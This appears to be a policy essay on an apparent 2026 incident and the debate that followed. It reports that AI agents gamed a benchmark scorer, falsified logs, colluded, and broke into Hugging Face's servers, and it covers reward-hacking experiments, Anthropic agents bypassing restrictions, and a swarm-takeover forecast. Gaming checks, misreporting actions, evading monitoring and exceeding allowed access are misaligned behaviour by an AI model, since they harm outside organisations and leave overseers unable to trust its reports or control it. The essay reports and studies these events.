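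Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. They held off submitting them because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine the record of their work and disqualify them. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built one, and the agents could have cheated successfully at once.

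The agents divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters pressured agents that had little budget left. The group also had conflicts, and it never found a general way to fool the scorer.

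On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning one of them found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others left their tasks to join it. By the afternoon they were running their own code on those servers and moving deeper into the company's systems.

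About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours when it began, more than 90 percent joined quickly. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared cheating research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one refused. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* paraphrases its reasoning, which called another agent's actions malicious.

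The agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that the log showed one command while the system ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Every case it found was a small test, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a person reading the log would still have seen the false entry.

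OpenAI did not stop the attack. It lost force on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and six days after the intrusion ended. It informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. According to the report, the agents had also exploited one other outside service. OpenAI had also disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

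The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. They could not run the main model themselves, and the transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR says are often unreliable. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

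The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they understood that it was not one of the targets OpenAI had given them, and both the isolation and the monitoring failed. The test's design probably made trouble more likely, because OpenAI asked its models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks and chose an unusually persistent model. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do anything similar. Even in this test, the 1,200 agents on the board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

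### Other reports and an experiment on cheating

Anthropic reported milder behaviour of the same kind in October 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension suggests the company did not yet trust its models to respect such limits on their own.

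*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents to test what makes such behaviour spread, which incidents alone cannot show. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could break the instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. Some agents worked alone, and others could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

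| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Catching a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

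Some of the results are more encouraging. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent, and when all the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. Satisfying a broken test is also a far smaller offence than breaking into a company. Still, the experiments plausibly explain how quickly the July agents joined one another, and they show that testing a model alone can miss what it does in a group.

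### The forecast that a swarm could take over the internet

Neither the July attack nor the incidents at Anthropic did much damage. Amodei's argument depends on what the same behaviour would do in stronger models. He wrote on September 12 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing after that. Trump administration officials deny that such behaviour could lead to catastrophe.

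His forecast covers March to September 2027, so it has not yet been tested. He called it a worry, and it concerns what a swarm could do, not what one probably will do. He published no calculation. The forecast assumes that hacking skill will keep improving at the recent pace and that models will stay about as misaligned as the July agents were. It also assumes that a group able to break into one company could break into a great many and keep control of them while their owners fought back.

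The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since produced strong evidence about how well models can hack. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

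*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, without help or instructions on how to proceed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July swarm, failed every time. The comparison is imperfect because Sol was not the main model in July, but it shows how far hacking skill advanced within months.

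Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
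- The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, as most organisations now do.

The lack of defenders is the limitation of Zero Energy that matters most for Amodei's forecast. A persistent botnet would have to survive while security teams, software makers and internet providers worked to remove it, and Zero Energy did not test this. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. Even a large share of those networks would be far less than the entire internet.

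The lack of safeguards weakens the result less than it may seem to, because safeguards of this kind mostly block harmful requests from customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That should hinder criminals, although about one trick in twelve still worked. But no customer asked the July agents to attack Hugging Face, so a filter on customers' requests would not have stopped them. Haigh also expects models with similar skills to become available for anyone to download during 2027, and people who run a model on their own machines can often remove its safeguards.

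A swarm would also need suitable computers to run on. Hijacked home computers can send traffic and spread malicious software, but a frontier model needs the specialised chips of a data center. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and their attack faded when their runs ended. To persist, a future swarm would have to move to computers its developer could not switch off, leave behind malicious software that worked without it, or go unnoticed. The last is plausible, since OpenAI took eight days to notice the July attack.

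Serious damage from a more capable swarm is therefore plausible, and the test results make it more plausible than it was in September. They do not show that Amodei's timetable is right or that a swarm could take over the whole internet. Such a takeover would be mainly an economic catastrophe, and the claim that AI could kill everyone depends on further steps that neither the incident nor the test addresses. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, drew a more urgent conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot and added, speaking only for herself, that it "might be the last one we get".

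### What developers could do with more time

Amodei thought a pause made "little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, and they sometimes misbehave in ways researchers can observe, so he now calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two, they could use it to greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

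Such a period could help answer several questions left by the July incident. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents' behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier episodes. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This requires retraining a model, which takes time and chips that a company in a race would rather use for its next product.

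Amodei also hopes that more time would let the public take part in deciding how society uses AI. Organisations that might be attacked could use the time too. Haigh advised them to fix security flaws within hours and to replace old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. These measures would reduce the damage if an AI system misbehaved, though they would not make it behave better.

Some people who fear AI far more than Amodei does think a year or two would be much too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that a halt to large training runs should be indefinite and worldwide. He believes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that researchers would have to succeed the first time because a failed attempt could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger's admission in September that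 Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence supports the first of these claims. The admission is consistent with Amodei's more limited claim that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, but a developer without a plan cannot say how long it needs to make one.

Even an extra year would require a much sharper slowdown than any company has announced. If a dangerous level of capability is 12 months away at the present pace, developers would have to work at half speed to delay it to 24 months. If it is six months away, they would have to work at a third of the present speed to gain a year. Gaining two years would require a third of the speed in the first case and a fifth in the second. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay are far shorter than a year. Amodei may have a later and more dangerous level in mind than the botnet he described, in which case a smaller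 slowdown would be enough, but his September essay does not define "critical levels of capability".

People who favour continued development make the opposite objection, that developers learn safety by building and deploying AI. OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that companies should release increasingly capable systems gradually, so that they and the public could learn from experience. Amodei's own explanation that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much lends this objection some support. Someone could say the same in 2029 about the models of 2026, and the right moment to slow down would never come. Slowing capabilities would also deprive safety researchers of stronger AI assistants, although Amodei's speed limit is meant to avoid this by letting a company use its newest model for safety work at once.

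Building more capable models has not consistently made them safer. OpenAI's Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused far more forbidden requests, but Astra's cancelled successor did worse in safety tests. Developers also learned from the July attack, which took place during testing, before the main model had any customers. Companies may therefore be able to learn much of what building teaches them without releasing anything, and they could study one generation of models thoroughly before they train the next.

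Both objections depend on how much researchers can learn about future models from present ones. Yudkowsky expects the lessons to stop applying at the point where failure is fatal, while the advocates of building think researchers can learn about each new model only by building it. Amodei's argument requires current models to resemble their successors closely enough that a method that works now will still work in a year or two. The experiments on cheating offer a little evidence, but it is inconclusive. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat, whereas other researchers found that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model. Anthropic may have learned how to train its models not to copy cheats. Vaid cautions, though, that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, in which case Opus 5.5 might cheat in a test that nobody has tried.

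## What officials deny when they dismiss catastrophic risk

Trump called the danger a hoax, but most of the officials who resisted a slowdown did not go that far. Michael Kratsios, Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent argued mainly about who should prevent a catastrophe and how. Their statements and Trump's contain four separate claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the other three.

| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
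|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe will not happen | Trump | Good evidence that its probability is more than negligible |
| It might happen, but existing powers are enough | Trump, Kratsios | A danger that officials would discover too late or could not legally stop |
| It might happen, but the gains are worth the risk | Trump; Johnson in part | A risk so large that a delay would prevent more harm than it caused |
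| It might happen, but the companies should deal with it | Trump, Kratsios, Johnson, Bessent | Competition that keeps companies from slowing down, or harm too large for them to pay for |

### Trump's statements in September

Trump first responded on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, telling reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). In the same answer he said "we can put guardrails", so he had not yet ruled out safety rules. He did not explain who the negative forces were, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

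On September 14 Trump published a series of much angrier posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" and later put it in the same class as climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Calling the risk a hoax is hard to reconcile with saying that AI needs a guardrail. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

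Trump's later statements focused more on growth. On September 19 he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and announced an AI czar. On September 29 he unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find government services, and said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. OpenAI had announced the day before that it was delaying its latest model because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to the Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Someone who took the danger seriously could still promise never to stifle AI if he thought the benefits were large enough.

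### "Things that won't happen"

Trump gave no reason for his confidence, but other sceptics have published theirs. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that important new technologies, from electric light to the internet, have regularly set off moral panics, and that people who predict an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. AI companies have also raised false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, which now looks primitive, because it feared that people would misuse the model. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

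The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is far more speculative than harms such as accidents or misuse. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail at that stage. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people and institutions allow it to do, and expect ordinary security measures to limit that power even if alignment fails.

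Their argument explains why misbehaviour in a test need not lead to disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat in an exercise, and nothing in METR's investigation suggests that they sought lasting control over anything. Every account of how such behaviour could end in mass deaths still includes steps that nobody has observed. Huang made the same point more crudely in July when he warned Washington against "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

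But the July attack also exposes a weakness in the argument. Nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face decided that the agents could be trusted with access to Hugging Face's servers. The agents got in using a password they found. Slow and careful adoption protects people from systems that need permission to do harm, but developers fear systems that can act without it.

The record of past panics is a reason to doubt warnings of catastrophe, but not to be certain they are wrong, because some alarms were correct. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the science for years, but the chemists were right, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. People tend not to remember correct warnings as panics, so a list of technology panics consists mostly of false alarms.

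Saying that a catastrophe "won't happen" is also a forecast, and even sceptical forecasters have been less sure than Trump. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and people with strong records of predicting world events for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the specialists and 0.38 percent among the forecasters, and months of debate barely brought the groups closer. These estimates support the view that extinction is very unlikely, but not that the risk is a hoax. Both predate ChatGPT, and nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100.

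Officials who call the risk a "hoax" are also accusing the people who warn of it of lying. Basu reports that David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the election season. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases of their agents hacking other companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation*. Meta's chief executive opposes a joint slowdown and would gain nothing from staging a scare in favour of one. Jacob Coxon, who quit his job at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Mint that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". This evidence answers only the charge of deceit, since sincere people can still be wrong about the future.

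### Powers the government already has

Kratsios gave the most specific defence of existing powers in an interview on *Fox News Sunday* on September 20. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, he said Washington did not lack tools, and recalled that a leading developer had taken down a model that summer after officials wrote to it about cybersecurity problems. He also wanted the government to approach safety by industry and by use, and rejected "one-size-fits-all approaches".

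There is a good case for relying on existing agencies, existing laws and presidential discretion. The Food and Drug Administration knows more about whether a diagnostic program is safe than a new AI agency would, and the Federal Aviation Administration knows more about autopilots. Fraud, computer intrusion and making biological weapons are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. Trump's claim about a strong president is sensible if it means that a president can act within a day, while Congress often needs years. With discretion, lawmakers also don't have to predict the danger correctly when they write the law.

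These powers work best when a product has a known use and officials can see the harm coming, and neither was true in July. The main OpenAI model had no customers, so no industry regulator was responsible for it, and OpenAI itself noticed suspicious activity only after the intrusion had ended. Criminal law is also a poor fit. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and as far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI intended the attack. Prosecutors can much more easily deal with a person who misuses AI than with a system that goes beyond its instructions.

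The letter that Kratsios described shows that officials can get a released model withdrawn once they have evidence against it, but not how they would get such evidence about a model that a company uses only internally. Bessent has said that the government's model reviews are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company proceeds despite safety concerns (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). To act quickly on a warning, a president also has to believe it, and Trump had told the public that warnings of this kind were false.

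### The cost of delay

Trump has often described AI as too valuable to restrain. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that he said it would bring "more good than bad", an admission that it will bring some bad. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes his prediction that AI and data centers will be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Johnson worried that regulation could "smother American innovation". Fortune (2026) reported in May that Sacks believes any federal regulation would delay AI's benefits. None of them said how large the benefits must be to justify a given level of risk.

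Some of the best support for this argument comes from Amodei himself. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would postpone roughly a decade's worth of medical advances, and people would die whom those advances could have saved.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it lost. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent 5 percent of those deaths, and slowing down postpones this by one year, 3 million people would die because of the delay. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The extra year would have to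 remove about a tenth of the risk if the forecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, and little more than a hundredth if the specialists' estimate of 3 percent is right.

On a more hopeful view, AI could prevent a third of all deaths, so a one-year delay would mean 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. For the delay to save as many lives as it loses, the extra year would have to remove almost two-thirds of a 0.38 percent risk of extinction, which few safety researchers would promise. Someone who expects enormous benefits and very little danger can therefore reasonably oppose a slowdown without believing that the danger is zero. But this calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

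The economic argument against a slowdown is strongest when the aim is to prevent the smaller catastrophe that Amodei described in September, a botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so a slowdown that cost 1 percent of one year's output would cost over $300 billion. At that cost, preventing the botnet alone would not justify a slowdown unless the attack were very likely. Amodei's case therefore depends on either the possibility of something much worse or a cheaper way to slow down.

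Some safety measures, probably including embedded evaluators, may slow development very little. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that regulation could create shared standards and "shouldn't have to slow us down". The harm from delay is a much weaker reason to oppose inspection than to oppose long waiting periods or limits on training.

### Leaving safety to the companies

Kratsios, Johnson and Bessent come closest to agreeing on who should act. "If you do believe that you're developing a technology that is unsafe", Kratsios said on Fox News, "you can just stop it". He saw no need to force the companies. Sacks told the executives much the same in a post on X. Trump adopted a similar view at about the time he signed the Accord. According to *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*, a report from the Egyptian news site El Balad, he told journalists that the country should rely largely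 on self-regulation, with the Justice Department and the FBI enforcing existing law.

On CNN's *State of the Union* on September 13, Johnson said it was "fine" if the people at the frontier of AI development wanted to slow down, but that Congress must not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium". He wanted those developers to meet with lawmakers and find the right balance, and thought the country should handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies. He also argued that China would benefit from a halt.

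Johnson's warning about haste deserves more attention than it got. If Congress had made the 2023 open letter a permanent law, it would have banned all models more powerful than GPT-4, the models that hundreds of millions of people now use. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. A rushed law can easily target the wrong thing and then be hard to repeal. But Johnson's interviewer, Jake Tapper, told him that nobody would accuse Congress of rushing to act on AI. Johnson was also rejecting a stronger measure than the one Amodei had proposed the day before.

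Bessent does not deny the danger. He took up AI policy after warnings that advanced models could threaten the systems banks use to send money, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that by May he was privately alarmed at how slowly the administration was moving. Brown reports that in September he discussed uncontrolled AI agents with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent objects to "alarmism without solutions", a phrase from his interview with *The Axios Show* quoted in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). He also told the interviewer that he wanted "safe acceleration" and more attention to resilience and defence. He replied "Well, then they should slow down" when the interviewer raised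 executives' warnings that they could lose control of their models.

Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make the creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that on CNBC on September 21 he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to". Zuckerberg relies on the same incentive. The reasoning is incomplete but sound. A company's engineers understand their models better than any official does, and liability does not require the government to guess in advance which precautions will work.

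Bessent was wrong about part of what he was opposing when he told the committee that the laboratories were asking for a liability exemption in return for slowing down. FedScoop notes that Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Such a waiver would protect the companies from antitrust law when they discuss safety, but not from lawsuits by people harmed by their products. OpenAI had given Bessent better grounds for suspicion by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

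Liability is weakest as a deterrent to the catastrophes in dispute. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. On CNBC, Bessent imagined a laboratory that announces a 10 percent chance of extinction and asks for protection from lawsuits. He was right that it should not get that protection, but the right to sue would do little to reassure anyone who believed the estimate.

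Amodei had objected to this division of labour before his September essay, telling *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves (Fortune, 2026). Bessent's advice assumes that a company is free to stop when it sees a danger. More than 1,000 employees had said in July that competition makes this very difficult, and the officials did not answer them.

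### Trump's question about ruinous regulation

On September 14 Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize the executives, and perhaps to suggest that something other than safety was behind their request.

The executives' request for strict rules can also be evidence that their fear is sincere. People seldom ask for things that would ruin them, so they are usually more believable when they do. If Trump is right that strict rules would bankrupt the companies, the executives' request suggests that they fear something worse than bankruptcy. Altman had also said that he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and companies do not normally put off raising money to keep up a pretence.

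The suspicious reading holds only if Trump's premise is false and the executives expect to survive the rules or profit from them. Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) cites Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, who argues that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that small competitors cannot afford, so that the two can form a "duopoly". Bessent described the companies' supposed request for a liability shield as "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Either explanation may be right, but neither is compatible with Trump's, because the same rules could not both bankrupt the large laboratories and secure their dominance.

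Industry leaders have asked for regulation before, though none expected it to destroy them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its main rivals opposed the law, partly because they expected limits on advertising to protect the market leader. Philip Morris had a selfish motive, and cigarettes were also deadly. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a product is dangerous from a company's selfish motive for requesting a rule, and a sincere motive shows only what the executives believe. The incidents and test results are better evidence of danger than the executives' motives.

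### Divided politicians

Kratsios described the calls in Congress for guardrails as "fearmongering" by Democrats before the November midterm elections, but some of the most prominent calls came from Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, went on the television programme *The View* to discuss legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", Mint reports. Cruz had long favoured light regulation. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked Johnson to call a "special session on AI", which is close to the emergency response Johnson warned against. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

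Democrats were more united in wanting action, but they disagreed about what to do. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", but his post named no remedy. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, also called for action, and House Democrats met privately on September 15 to discuss AI. Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving models. Bernie Sanders, who wanted to pause AI development altogether, was due to speak at the same Washington conference as Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of Trump.

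Trump's own supporters disagree as well. According to a Fortune headline in May, much of his movement favours AI regulation. Trump has tended to merge this disagreement with opposition to data centers, as when he wrote of a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, cited by The New Republic, 75 percent of people opposed data center development in their communities. Many of them worry about electricity bills and water, which people can do without having heard of misaligned agents. The survey shows that AI had become a political liability for the president, but it is poor evidence of how many voters fear a catastrophe.

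Some senators who did not dismiss the danger still doubted that Congress would act. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had failed to pass a budget and asked why anyone thought it would act on AI.

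## Whether companies can slow down without government help

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thought that Amodei and Altman were asking for permission they did not need. On September 13, 2026, the day after they called for slower progress, he told them on X to "go ahead". Townhall (2026) reprints his post, in which he made six claims:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier. They have a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and capability, and they say themselves that their lead is growing.
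2. If their unreleased models frighten them, they can simply slow down.
3. They do not need the government to suspend antitrust law, which would let them form a cartel.
4. They do not need an official approval process that overrides product liability.
5. They already have a selfish reason to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack by their products could cost them enormous sums and customers prefer predictable models.
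6. Demanding regulation as the price of slowing down will look like blackmail.

Sacks also doubted that the executives were acting altruistically and that METR was independent of Anthropic. These doubts are about motives, and a company with selfish motives may still be unable to slow down alone.

The supposed duopoly leaves out Google. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with both Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Even if only two companies mattered, each would still have to worry about the other. Sacks came close to admitting this when he advised the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law is especially strict about such agreements between competitors.

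### A game with two companies

The companies answer that the first to slow down would lose ground to its competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites an earlier paper by Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors. Askell and her co-authors call the race a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

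A simple game shows how this can happen. The table gives illustrative payoffs to one company, whose rival faces the same choice. In the table, *c* is the liability a company expects to pay for racing, which is the chance of a payout multiplied by the amount paid.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

Suppose at first that *c* is zero. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

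Liability can change this by raising *c* above 1. Racing then yields less than 3 if the rival slows and less than 0 if the rival races, so slowing is better in both cases. In effect, Sacks believes that *c* is already greater than 1 and Amodei believes it is not, so their dispute is partly about the size of *c*, which nobody has estimated.

Amodei's preferred remedy would also make racing more expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his September essay, in which he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A fine for racing would work like *c*, except that a legislature could choose its size.

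Executives who fear a catastrophe have a further reason to slow down, whatever the courts do, so Sacks can fairly ask why they race if they believe racing could kill everyone. One possible answer is that a company removes little of the danger by stopping while its rival continues. Suppose this fear lowers a company's payoff for racing from 4 points to 2 if its rival slows, but only from 1 to 0.5 if its rival races. Slowing still gives the company 3 points if its rival slows and 0 if its rival races. Each company then does best by matching its rival, so it does whatever it expects the other to do.

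Anthropic took roughly this position in June. In a passage Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It thought stopping alone would mainly change which company was in front. If Anthropic described its situation correctly, the companies need proof of one another's conduct more than the threat of punishment, and embedded evaluators could supply some of that proof.

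Companies also make this choice repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. In the earlier case where *c* is zero, each company might slow down until the other races, and then race forever. A company that breaks this arrangement gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but loses 2 points in every later round. Each company will therefore keep slowing down as long as it values each round at more than a third of the one before. The arrangement fails if a company can race in secret, or if a single round of racing gives it a permanent lead. People who expect runaway recursive self-improvement think such a lead is possible.

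### How strong an incentive liability provides

Sacks is right that the legal risk is real. By October 23 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any that suffered losses might sue. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, has asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

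Companies have taken dangerous shortcuts before, even when an accident could cost them heavily. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max airliner while trying to catch up with Airbus. Boeing did this even though it had a regulator and every reason to expect lawsuits and lost orders after a crash. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

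Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In the game, suppose one point is worth $50 billion and the company owns $800 billion. If racing creates a 50 percent chance of $120 billion in damage, the company expects to pay $60 billion, so *c* is 1.2 and it slows. If racing instead creates a 5 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, more than eight times as much. But the company can lose only the $800 billion it owns, so it expects to pay $40 billion, *c* is 0.8, and it races.

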